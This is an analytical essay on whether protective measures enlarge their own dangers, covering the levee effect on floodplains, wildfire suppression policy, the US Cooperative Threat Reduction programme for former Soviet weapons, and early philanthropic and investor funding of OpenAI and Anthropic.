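The Flood Control Act of 1936 began a huge federal programme of levee building. The geographer Gilbert White, in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), argued that such works would not solve the problem by themselves, because people would respond by building on the floodplain. According to *Interview with Gilbert F. White*, he had begun to question levees and dams before he wrote the work as a dissertation in 1942. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Gilbert F. White, PhD* quotes his best-known line: "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man." White therefore wanted governments to limit building on floodplains as well as controlling floods.

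Researchers now call this response the levee effect. Once a levee stops the small floods that used to come every few years, the land behind it gains value and people build homes and shops there. Residents who have never seen a flood have little reason to raise their floors or buy insurance. American rules add to this because they usually don't require owners to buy flood insurance if their levee meets the federal standard of protecting against a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year. When a larger flood gets past the levee, it reaches more buildings, often with deeper water than the floods the levee stopped.

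After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress approved stronger levees, and builders developed low-lying land in the east of the city. The levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and water covered about 80% of the city.

But people also build on floodplains for reasons unrelated to levees. Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks* describes later work in which White and his associates found highway planners choosing floodplains because the land was level. They also found developers moving in as soon as new flood defences were under way.

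### A town that grows behind its levee

Suppose a river has a 10% chance each year of flooding a town of 1,000 homes, and each flood does $50,000 of damage per home. A new levee cuts the annual chance to 1%. The floods that still get in are the deep ones, which do $120,000 of damage per home. Over the next forty years the town grows to 5,000 homes.

| | Homes | Chance of a flood per year | Damage per flood | Expected damage per year |
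|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levee | 1,000 | 10% | $50 million | $5 million |
| Just after the levee | 1,000 | 1% | $120 million | $1.2 million |
| Forty years later | 5,000 | 1% | $600 million | $6 million |

Floods are ten times rarer than before the levee, but each does twelve times as much damage, so expected damage is 20% higher.

This doesn't show that the levee did harm, because the town might have grown without it. If the town would have reached 1,500 homes anyway, expected damage without the levee would be $7.5 million a year, and the levee prevents a fifth of that. The levee increases expected damage only if the town would otherwise have stayed below 1,200 homes. Even then, some of the newcomers would have faced floods or other dangers elsewhere, and they presumably benefit from living by the river.

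### How much extra building levees cause

*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, a 2023 paper in Nature Sustainability, points out that for decades writers on floods mostly assumed that levees encouraged building, without measuring by how much. Meng Ding, Peirong Lin and their colleagues compared the growth of built-up land in American floodplains before and after levee construction, with growth in the surrounding counties as a baseline. They found that floodplain growth sped up by about 60% after levee construction, compared with about 30% in the counties. If the floodplains would otherwise have kept pace with their counties, the levees made them grow about a quarter faster.

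The effect is real but far smaller than the fivefold growth in the example, and some of it may not be due to levees. Governments tend to build levees where they expect a town to grow, which would produce the same pattern. The team also reported that the effect had reversed in recent decades.

Other recent figures on floodplain building are mixed. Americans developed more than two million acres of floodplain in two decades, and about half of the new floodplain housing was in Florida, according to ENN's *Over Two-Million Acres of Floodplain Development Occurred in U.S.* But Abedin, Zou and colleagues (2024) found in *Deciphering spatial-temporal dynamics of flood exposure in the United States* that the rate of development in flood zones fell steadily from 2001 to 2019. Planning researcher Miyuki Hino says in Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows*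 (2024) that the situation is "not as bad as you think".

These national figures include much land with no levee, so they don't test White's argument directly. But Abedin and colleagues found that most counties that flooded more often were better at avoiding development in flood zones, which fits the argument well. If people learn from the floods they experience, a levee that stops all but the rarest floods leaves them few chances to learn.

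Rules can have a similar effect. American insurance requirements and building restrictions depend on whether a property lies inside the mapped 100-year floodplain. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (2024) proposes that this boundary may increase risk, because people can assume that land just outside it is safe.

Levees also prevent a lot of damage. In American metropolitan areas, they reduced flood losses by up to $20,000 per insurance policyholder, more than any other kind of flood-control structure compared, according to *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026). This is compatible with the levee effect, because total losses can rise with the number of households even as losses per household fall. In the imaginary town, expected damage per home falls from $5,000 to $1,200 a year, although the town's total rises.

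On this evidence, a levee around an existing city probably reduces total harm, even if the city then grows somewhat faster. The case against levees is much stronger where they open nearly empty land to builders. Planners who assume that the number of homes won't change will overestimate the benefit of both kinds of levee. *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019) makes the related point that a defence's effectiveness changes over time with what people build behind it.

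### Why putting out small fires can make later fires worse

In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted the "10 a.m. policy", under which crews tried to control every fire by ten o'clock the morning after someone reported it. The agency dropped the policy in the 1970s, after ecologists showed that many forests depend on fire. In dry pine forests, low flames used to pass through every few years or decades and burn off fallen needles, brush and young trees. Without these fires the fuel builds up, and a later fire can climb through it into the treetops and become much harder to stop.

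Firefighting would raise the share of fires that are severe even if no fuel built up. Suppose that 90 of every 100 fires are mild and 10 are severe, and that crews stop 95% of the mild ones but only 20% of the severe ones. That leaves an average of 4.5 mild fires and 8 severe ones. The severe share rises from 10% to 64%, even though the number of severe fires falls from 10 to 8.

Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this the "suppression bias". They used a simulation because people fight fires almost everywhere, leaving hardly any untouched landscape for comparison. They simulated millions of fires under five policies, keeping each fire's weather, fuel and terrain the same across policies. The policies ranged from no firefighting to a "maximum" policy under which crews reached each fire within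 an hour.

In the model, maximum suppression more than doubled the average share of a fire's area that burned severely, compared with no firefighting. The increase in average severity matched the effect of 102 years of fuel accumulation, or of 102 years of drying from climate change under a high-emissions scenario. With slower warming, drying would take even longer to have the same effect. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area under maximum suppression, compared with 4% without it. The actual American figure is 98%, fairly close to the model's result under maximum suppression.

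Earlier fires in the simulation had no effect on later ones, so it excluded the fuel build-up that firefighting causes. Kreider and colleagues think this may make their results too low. However, the simulated fuel was continuous, so a fire never ran into a river, a road or a recently burned patch that might have stopped it.

The results also concern the severity of the fires that remain, and firefighting still reduced the total area burned. If it halves the area while doubling the severe share, the severely burned area stays the same. In the simulation the reduction was probably much larger than half, because crews held 97% to 99% of fires below 300 acres in all but the most extreme conditions. The reduction shrank as the climate dried, because burned area grew by 5.0% a year with maximum suppression and by 1.8% without it. At those rates, an initial 90% reduction would take about 74 years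 to disappear. The study therefore gives good reason to expect the fires that escape to be more severe, but it doesn't show that firefighting has increased total damage.

### Climate, and homes in the path of fires

Whether suppression leads to large fires also depends on the vegetation. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* cites work by the ecologist Max Moritz, who concluded that firefighting had not caused large fires in California's shrublands. They burn intensely even without decades of fuel buildup, so the argument about dry pine forests doesn't apply to them.

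The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 began in this kind of country. Winds gusted to 100 miles an hour, and the Palisades and Eaton fires killed more than 30 people and destroyed 16,000 structures, according to the National Interagency Coordination Center's *Wildland Fire Summary and Statistics Annual Report 2025*. They burned almost 38,000 acres, less than 1% of the area burned in the United States that year. The year's largest fire, at the Grand Canyon, burned almost four times as much land. The losses in Los Angeles were high mainly because the wind drove the fires into dense neighbourhoods.

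Firefighting may encourage people to build near forests and hills, as levees do on floodplains, since the public pays for much of the protection. But many people would want to live there anyway.

The averages below show how American fires have changed and come from the yearly totals in the National Interagency Fire Center's *Federal Firefighting Costs (Suppression Only)*.

| Average per year | 1985–1989 | 2017–2021 |
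|---|---|---|
| Fires | 72,300 | 59,600 |
| Acres burned | 3.0 million | 8.1 million |
| Acres per fire | 41 | 137 |
| Federal spending on suppression | $371 million | $2.9 billion |

Consumer prices a little more than doubled over this period, so real spending more than tripled. There were fewer fires, but the average fire was over three times as large. Fuel build-up and a hotter, drier climate would both produce this pattern. National totals can't separate the two causes or show how much would have burned if the government had spent less.

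### American fire policy in 2026

The Forest Service still spends far more on fighting fires than on preventing severe ones. From fiscal year 2017 to 2026, it received roughly $35 billion for suppression and preparedness and $7.7 billion for reducing risk before fires start, such as by thinning forests and setting controlled fires, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *U.S. Forest Service Wildfire Spending Accounts* (2026). Congress has also provided a reserve, shared with the Interior Department, for years when the firefighting budget runs out. The agencies can spend this reserve only on emergency suppression, and its limit has risen by $100 million a year, to $2.85 billion in 2026.

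Policy has also moved back towards putting out every fire. In April, U.S. Forest Service chief Tom Schultz told regional managers that "every unplanned ignition" in the national forests would be met with full suppression. The agency's *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026) argues that lives and homes are at risk whenever a fire starts. It also reports that the area burned in 2025 was nearly half the ten-year average, although more fires had started in national forests than in any year since 2016. AP's *'Full suppression'* (2026) calls the policy a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend towards using fire to manage land. The Interior Department has merged its crews into a new U.S. Wildland Fire Service that takes the same approach, but Congress did not approve a plan to move the Forest Service's fire programme there.

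Full suppression doesn't have to lead to more fuel if crews remove enough of it in other ways. In his letter, Schultz calls fire "a natural and necessary part of our landscapes" and supports controlled burning in the areas at highest risk. But NationofChange's *Wildfire mitigation work drops by 35% in 2025* (2026) reports a steep fall in this work and quotes a conservation advocate who blames the old 10 a.m. policy for today's problem. According to National Forest Advocates, Schultz told Congress in July 2026 that the agency had treated nearly 2.5 million acres so far that fiscal year, towards a target of 3.6 million. Such totals may overstate progress, because in the past the agency has counted the same acres several times when crews treated them in different ways.

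By 9 September 2026, U.S. wildfires had burned more than 8.4 million acres, already 1.3 million above the recent average for a full year (Schneid, *The U.S. Is Having One of Its Most Active Wildfire Seasons*, 2026). Twenty firefighters had died by mid-October (Woodhouse, *In lives and homes, 2026 wildfire season exacted a high toll*, 2026). Oregon had fewer fires but record damage after a record-low snowpack (OPB, *Fewer fires, record damage*, 2026).

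Neither the season nor the low total in 2025 is strong evidence for or against full suppression, because weather explains much of the difference between one year and the next, while fuel takes decades to build up. A more immediate worry is that crews may be busy with harmless fires when dangerous ones start. The Colorado Sun's *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (2026) reported in August that some requests for help were going unanswered, although the country had been at its highest level of firefighting readiness since 18 July.

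### Danger that builds up over decades

Risk compensation in drivers happens quickly, and drivers who take more risks are usually exposed to the resulting crashes themselves. By contrast, the danger behind a levee or in an unburned forest builds up over decades even if nobody acts recklessly, and the people who choose the protection often don't suffer the later loss.

The imaginary town has a 67% chance of going forty years without a flood getting past the levee, compared with about a 1.5% chance of avoiding floods for that long without one. An official who reviewed the project after forty years would therefore probably find no flood losses, even though expected damage was higher than before the levee was built. By the time a flood came, most of the people who approved the levee would have retired, and the loss would fall on families who had bought their homes since and on taxpayers who paid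 for disaster relief. Until then, the town would have collected property tax on 4,000 extra homes.

Fire managers face a similar imbalance. A manager who lets a mild fire burn will take the blame if it escapes, while the benefit of having less fuel goes to whoever runs the forest decades later. Kreider and colleagues also point out that when crews put out the mild fires, most people see only the destructive ones, which makes them less willing to let any fire burn.

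The protection also becomes harder to give up. It isn't safe to remove a levee with 5,000 homes behind it, or to let a summer fire burn through a dense forest next to houses. Crews can still reduce the fuel by thinning the forest and burning it in mild weather, but moving people off a floodplain is slower and more expensive. Acting while the danger is still growing would be cheaper. Officials could see that growth if they tracked the number of homes behind each levee and the amount of fuel in each forest as closely as they track each year's losses.

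## Cooperative Threat Reduction: a programme that did not enlarge its danger

In late 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the US Congress set aside money to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The resulting programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction, helped take thousands of nuclear warheads out of service over the next two decades. Critics warned that the aid would free Russian money for new weapons and keep weapons institutes open. They were probably right about the institutes, but there is little evidence that the programme made a nuclear attack or theft more likely. The biological work is harder to judge, because it moved from dismantling germ-weapons plants to building laboratories.

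### The Soviet arsenal in 1991

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but it left American officials unsure who would control some 30,000 nuclear weapons. By the end of the year Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, all now independent, had long-range nuclear weapons on their territory. Ukraine and Kazakhstan each had more than a thousand warheads, more than Britain, France or China.

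Bomb material was also at risk. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reported that the former Soviet Union had hundreds of tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium at 80 to 100 sites, mostly in Russia. The sites tracked it on paper, so they could not quickly tell whether any was missing.

Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, proposed letting the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its budget to help destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons, move and store them safely, and stop them from spreading. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, Nunn told colleagues that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or the greatest proliferation. The Senate passed the measure by 86 votes to 8.

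Protection was plainly the main purpose. William Perry, a later defense secretary, called the programme "defense by other means".

### What the programme removed

The Defense Department kept a running count of the weapons eliminated, and Lugar's office published the count for years. These are the approximate totals from when the main agreement with Russia was about to expire.

| Item | Approximate total by early 2013 |
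|---|---|
| Long-range warheads deactivated | 7,600 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 900 |
| Missile silos destroyed | 500 |
| Ballistic missile submarines destroyed | 33 |
| Bombers destroyed | 155 |

"Deactivated" means that crews took a warhead off its missile or bomber, not that they destroyed it. Russia dismantled warheads itself and told the United States that it did not need help.

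The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November. All went to Russia. The United States also bought 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it out in 1994. That was enough for about 24 bombs, by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms a bomb.

Russia also had 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States helped build a destruction plant at Shchuch'ye, in the southern Urals, and Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a Soviet-designed nerve agent in Salisbury, which suggests that the declaration was incomplete.

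The Defense Department spent roughly $8–9 billion on the programme over two decades. Other departments spent billions more on related work, such as guarding nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service put total American spending on threat reduction at about $1.65 billion in the 2013 fiscal year, though some of that went to countries outside the former Soviet Union.

### How much the aid contributed

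The Defense Department tended to credit the programme with everything that Russia and its neighbours scrapped. In 1995 it told GAO that the programme had helped eliminate about 630 launchers and bombers since the Soviet collapse. GAO replied that Russia had disposed of more than 400 of them by July 1994, and American dismantling equipment did not start to arrive until September. The department also said Russia was using American guillotine shears to cut up bombers, but the shears had not yet cut any.

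So American equipment could have helped with at most 230 of the 630, or a little over a third. Russia would presumably have scrapped many of those anyway, because the START I treaty, signed in 1991, limited each side's long-range weapons. By April 1995 Russia had met the treaty's limit on missiles and bombers.

Ukraine is a much better case for the programme. It had 176 missiles in silos and no means of dismantling them to the treaty's standards. The United States supplied cranes, vehicles, fuel, tyres and batteries that helped Ukrainian crews remove the warheads, and by April 1995 about 700 had gone to Russia. Ukrainian officials told GAO that the work would stop without the aid. Ukraine also needed the housing that the programme built for former Soviet officers, which critics mocked, because its law entitled demobilised officers to homes and the government could not afford enough of them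 to disband its missile units on time.

The offer of aid may have mattered more than the equipment. The State and Defense Departments said the offer had helped persuade Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up nuclear weapons. GAO did not dispute this, but nobody can separate the effect of the aid from the effects of American diplomatic pressure, the security assurances Ukraine received in 1994 and the cost of keeping the weapons.

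Removing Ukraine's nuclear weapons may also have done serious harm. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent against Russia, and Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022 have made his argument look stronger. But Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine would have needed time and a lot of money to gain control of the weapons, and Russia might have attacked to prevent it. The loss of a Ukrainian deterrent is the best argument that the programme did net harm, but it depends on a guess about how a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have fared.

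### Whether the aid paid for new Russian weapons

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in the mid-1990s that the programme might make Americans less safe. It said the aid had eased the Russian military's budget problems and so freed money for modern weapons and for the war in Chechnya, a breakaway region that Russia invaded in December 1994. This fungibility argument applies even though the Defense Department supplied equipment and services instead of cash, because Russia still saved whatever it would otherwise have spent on them.

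How much money the aid freed depends on f, the share of the aid that paid for work the recipient would have done anyway. For Russian missile launchers, f may well have been high, because Russia had scrapped many without help. For the security equipment, it was probably low. The United States gave Russia 115 free kits to make the rail cars that carried warheads safer, and Russia was so short of money that it installed them late. In Ukraine, f was close to zero.

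The amounts were also too small to support the claim about Chechnya. The Pentagon had paid out $49.5 million for all four countries by June 1994, six months before the invasion, and $177 million by May 1995. Contractors had done more work than it had paid for, perhaps twice as much. But Russia was spending at least $10 billion a year on defence, even at market exchange rates. If f had been 1 for every project, the aid would have freed about 1% of Russia's defence spending over those three years.

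Cato also complained that the programme had done "very little" so far, in which case it is unlikely to have relieved Russia's military budget by much. The argument that it did is stronger for later years, when annual spending on the programme was far larger. But by then Russia was earning much more from oil, which is a likelier source of money for its new missiles.

Wasted spending was a bigger problem than diversion. In 1995 Russian officials told GAO that disposing of rocket fuel was among their worst bottlenecks, so the United States spent roughly $95 million on a plant in Siberia to process it. Russia then used the fuel for commercial space launches, which left none for the plant to process.

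### Paying weapons scientists to stay

The programme also tried to keep Soviet weapons experts from selling their skills. Many institutes had stopped paying salaries regularly, and American officials assumed that a financially desperate weapons scientist was a proliferation risk, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*. They feared that departing scientists would strengthen someone else's nuclear programme, whereas the aid that Hymans studied in Yugoslavia had weakened the programme there by making it easier for scientists to leave.

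In 1994 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia opened the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It gave weapons scientists grants for peaceful research and paid them directly every quarter, so that their institutes could not take the money. An institute could receive up to 10% for overheads, but only after a project had succeeded.

GAO warned in 1995 that some of these scientists might still be spending part of their time on weapons. Some spent as little as 10% of their time on ISTC projects and remained employed by weapons institutes. The centre tracked only the hours it paid for. ISTC officials doubted that many were doing other work and said scientists kept their old jobs for the social benefits.

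Newspapers covering a draft of GAO's report implied that the United States was paying for Russian bombs. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), which drew on visits to 13 institutes and meetings with about 100 scientists, found no evidence that the centre's money supported military work. That is only mildly reassuring, since an institute could easily have hidden such work from visitors. But the assessment also pointed out that the centre was trying to keep Russians from working on other countries' weapons and had never tried to stop them from working on Russia's own.

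By March 1996 about 12,500 scientists and engineers had received some salary from the ISTC. The committee concluded that the centre had met its main objective of offering them peaceful work, although this doesn't show how many would otherwise have sold their skills.

The critics were probably right that the grants kept some weapons institutes alive. The ISTC supplied 10% to 50% of the budget at several that the committee visited. At Arzamas-16, where Soviet physicists designed their first bomb, it paid some 1,200 scientists for about half their time. But Russia already had thousands of warheads and the people to design more, so an extra designer at Arzamas-16 added little to the danger, whereas the same person could have spared a country without the bomb years of work. If the grants kept even a few designers from moving to such a country, they were probably worth it.

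A separate Energy Department programme had weaker controls. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that only 37% of the $63.5 million the programme had spent by mid-1998 had reached institutes in the former Soviet Union. Most of the rest went to the department's own laboratories in the United States. Some recipients were working on Russian weapons while receiving the money, and some dual-use projects may have unintentionally revealed defence-related information. The programme had also failed to create lasting commercial jobs.

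Nine years later, GAO reported that many recipients were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons and that the money was helping Russia and Ukraine train new scientists (Digges 2008). This is the closest any finding about the scientist programmes comes to showing that protective funding enlarged a hazard, because the money added to the number of people with dual-use skills. Nobody has shown that any of these new scientists went on to build weapons.

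### Ball and Gerber's survey

Deborah Yarsike Ball, a security analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, asked Russian scientists whether they would consider working for a hostile state. About one in five said they would (Ball and Gerber 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*).

They surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Half had received a Western grant, 12% had applied and been turned down, and 38% had never applied. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, reports that 12% of the scientists with a Western grant would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, compared with 25% of those without one.

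Each group had about 300 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the survey had been a simple random sample, the 95% range for the gap would be about 7 to 19 percentage points. If the grants caused the whole gap and had the same effect on the 12,500 people the ISTC had paid by 1996, about 1,600 fewer of them would have been open to such a move.

But the grants may not have caused recipients' lower willingness to work in Iran. Scientists who won them were probably better known abroad and had more job options, so they would have had less reason to consider Iran anyway. Ball and Gerber had a partial answer, because recipients of Western grants were also less willing than scientists who had won only Russian grants. Comparing recipients with rejected applicants alone would have been more informative, but there were only about 70 rejected applicants.

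The survey had other limits. The ministry that ran Russia's nuclear weapons complex refused the researchers access, so the results leave out the scientists whom the programme most wanted to keep in Russia. The State Department paid for the survey to evaluate its own grants, and recipients may have guessed which answer their sponsors preferred. Scientists who said they would consider a move might also never have made one.

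Two of the findings suggest that officials had chosen recipients by the wrong criteria. Scientists who had done weapons research were no more willing to leave than those who had not, and older scientists were less willing than younger ones. So the young recipients GAO complained about may have been more tempted to leave than the veterans, although they had fewer secrets to sell.

### What nobody knows about the scientists

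The officials running these programmes could not say how many people they were trying to reach. In 1995 ISTC officials put the core group of experts at 3,000. By 2001 GAO quoted an estimate of 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, of whom about 6,500, or roughly 9% to 22%, had worked on American-funded projects the year before.

There is also no reliable count of those who left. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a Pentagon adviser as saying that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, had emigrated. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a former institute director, wrote in his memoirs that in March 1992 he was desperate enough to offer his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

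In 1995 the State Department told GAO that most of the scientists appeared to be staying in Russia, but it was hard to say whether the ISTC was the reason. Family, language and patriotism would have kept many of them there without a grant. At least one weapons expert did go abroad. The IAEA reported in 2011 that a foreigner who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002.

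Scientists could also spread their knowledge without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift from emigration to training foreigners at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998, for example, the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Grants to individual scientists did little to stop an institute from selling places to foreign students.

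The case for the grants is therefore that they cost little compared with the harm one successful defection could do. That is a reasonable bet, but the evidence that it worked is much weaker than the evidence on missiles in Ukraine.

### Laboratories in Georgia, Ukraine and elsewhere

The Soviet Union also left behind a germ-weapons complex. GAO's *Biological Weapons*, published in 2000, reported that this included as many as 15,000 underpaid scientists, specialised equipment and large collections of dangerous germs. Some of the early American money paid for destruction, including dismantling a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have made anthrax by the ton.

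The programme then shifted towards biological work. The United States built a large public health laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia, now called the Lugar Center, and another in Almaty, Kazakhstan. In Ukraine it spent about $200 million from 2005 onwards on 46 laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites. It also paid for disease surveillance in Africa and South-East Asia. By the 2016 fiscal year, biological work made up nearly 60% of the Defense Department's request for the whole programme, according to the Congressional Research Service.

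The programme's biological branch resembles the laboratory expansion in the United States after the anthrax letters, since it added equipment and trained people. Its defenders say it made existing collections safer, because the germs had been kept in old institutes with poor locks and freezers. Suppose ten such institutes each have a 2% chance a year of a theft or release, and a government moves all their germs into one new building with a 1% chance. Expected incidents fall from 0.2 a year to 0.01. But germs are easy to copy, and if the old institutes keep samples and go on as before, the new building instead raises the figure to 0.21.

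In most countries, it is not publicly clear which of these happened. No independent investigator has traced an outbreak to one of the laboratories, and better surveillance helps against natural disease whether or not it improves security. But war can make laboratories less safe despite careful planning. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded, the World Health Organization advised Ukraine to destroy its most dangerous samples in case fighting released them.

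That same month Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukraine. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such programme but had no mandate to investigate. Russian biologists who read the documents Moscow published said the strains listed were ordinary. In November 2022 Russia asked the Council to set up an inquiry, but only China voted with it, while three members voted against and ten abstained. Russia had made similar claims about the Tbilisi laboratory, and in 2018 Georgia opened the building to experts from more than a dozen countries, who found nothing suspicious.

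The subject came up again in June 2026. RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine* reports that the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released evidence of "longstanding" American funding for more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries. Sceptics were unsurprised, as the headline of Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's not-so-shocking revelation of U.S.-funded veterinary biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) suggests. The United States had described this funding in public for years. Its funding of laboratories that handle dangerous germs is not evidence that those laboratories made weapons.

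So there is very little evidence for the accusation of weapons work. The laboratories did cause diplomatic harm, because they gave Russia a way to justify its invasion. Satellite images published in 2024 showed Russia enlarging a military biology site near Moscow. There is no sign that the American laboratories caused this, though Russia could cite them as an excuse.

The biological branch probably made some old collections safer and improved the response to natural outbreaks, but its effect on the total risk from laboratories is unknown. Calling it part of a great disarmament success credits it with results that came from the missile work.

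### Why the missile work did not backfire

The Defense Department planned to spend about half of its Cooperative Threat Reduction money for 1992 to 1997 on destroying existing missiles, bombers and chemical weapons, and roughly a quarter on improving control of warheads and bomb material. The START I treaty also limited the former Soviet states to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Without that limit, Russia could have replaced every missile the United States helped it destroy.

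The programme also gave no financial reason to make more weapons, because it covered the cost of dismantling a missile and left no profit. Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, by contrast, were worth far more than the destruction cost. Building a missile just to have the Americans scrap it would have cost more than the equipment they supplied was worth.

The work was also easy to verify. Inspectors and satellites could count silos and submarines, and the agreements let Americans check how recipients used the equipment. The Pentagon did not complete its first checks until 1995, but the United States was willing to withhold aid. When Russia changed the design of a storage site for bomb material without consultation in 1994, the United States froze deliveries of construction equipment until it got answers. India's suppliers had no such leverage over the CIRUS reactor once it was running.

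Finally, the aid gave Russia little knowledge it could use in a weapon. Shears, cranes and armoured blankets for warheads don't help anyone design a bomb, and Russia already knew how. This is much less true of the science grants and the laboratories, which supplied skills and equipment that recipients could put to other uses. The results of those parts of the programme are also the hardest to count.

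### The programme in 2026

Russia announced in 2012 that it would not renew the main agreement, which expired in June 2013. Some nuclear security work continued under another agreement, but Russia stopped most of it at the end of 2014. Russia left the ISTC in 2015, and the centre now operates from Kazakhstan.

The programme had already begun working elsewhere. In 2014 it helped neutralise about 600 tonnes of Syrian chemical weapons material aboard an American ship. It now covers biological threats, nuclear and chemical security, smuggling, and the transport and destruction of weapons. The Department of War's (formerly Defense) *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* lists the programme's budget as $282.8 million for fiscal 2026 and requests $221.3 million for 2027, a cut of 22%. After inflation, the request is worth about a quarter of the $400 million Congress authorised in 1991.

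New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia can now legally build any number of missiles, including replacements for those the programme destroyed.

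## What AI safety money has paid for

Unlike the money spent on destroying Soviet missiles, AI safety funding has mostly paid for research and skilled people, both of which can also make AI more powerful. The money comes from a few wealthy donors, governments and AI companies. Critics say that some of it helped build the companies and products that now worry the donors. Defenders reply that others would have built them anyway, probably with less care.

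### Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art, so the grant paid at least partly for capabilities work, as Open Philanthropy knew.

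Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI mainly to gain influence over it. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on risk. In the same year, it gave one of those groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an eighth as much as it gave OpenAI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017).

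The funder also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Some of the people best qualified to judge the grant were therefore close to both the funder and OpenAI, though this doesn't mean the grant was a mistake.

The grant easily passes the purpose test, but its effect on OpenAI's progress is harder to judge. OpenAI said in 2024 that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so Open Philanthropy may have supplied about a fifth of the total, a large share for an organisation that did not yet have a commercial product. But OpenAI had other rich backers, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Without the grant, OpenAI would probably have grown a little more slowly or asked someone else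 for the money.

The effect of the board seat is just as hard to determine. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it that year and was one of the four directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. Nobody has shown that the grant influenced who sat on the board two years after Karnofsky left. If it did, an admirer could credit it with helping to establish a board willing to act against the company's commercial interests, though a critic could reply that the board's power turned out to be weak when the directors used it.

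Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" and to review the grant in depth after three years. It does not appear to have published that review, so the public record covers the grant's aims much better than its results. Karnofsky acknowledged in a 2023 interview that some people thought OpenAI had been bad for the world on balance.

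### The first investors in Anthropic

In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which they presented as a company focused on safety. Much of its early money came from people who were worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety, led the first investment round, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was then a major donor to the same causes, led the second round.

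| Year | Recipient | Amount | Main source | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | Open Philanthropy | Grant, with a board seat |
| 2017 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $3.75 million over three years | Open Philanthropy | Grant |
| 2021 | Anthropic | $124 million | Tallinn and others | Shares |
| 2022 | Anthropic | $580 million | Bankman-Fried's company FTX and others | Shares |

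Investors, unlike grantmakers, hope to make money, so these rounds meet the purpose test less clearly. Bankman-Fried is a particularly poor example of a protective funder. A court later convicted him of stealing his customers' money, and the administrators of his bankrupt company sold its Anthropic shares for more than $1.3 billion to help repay them.

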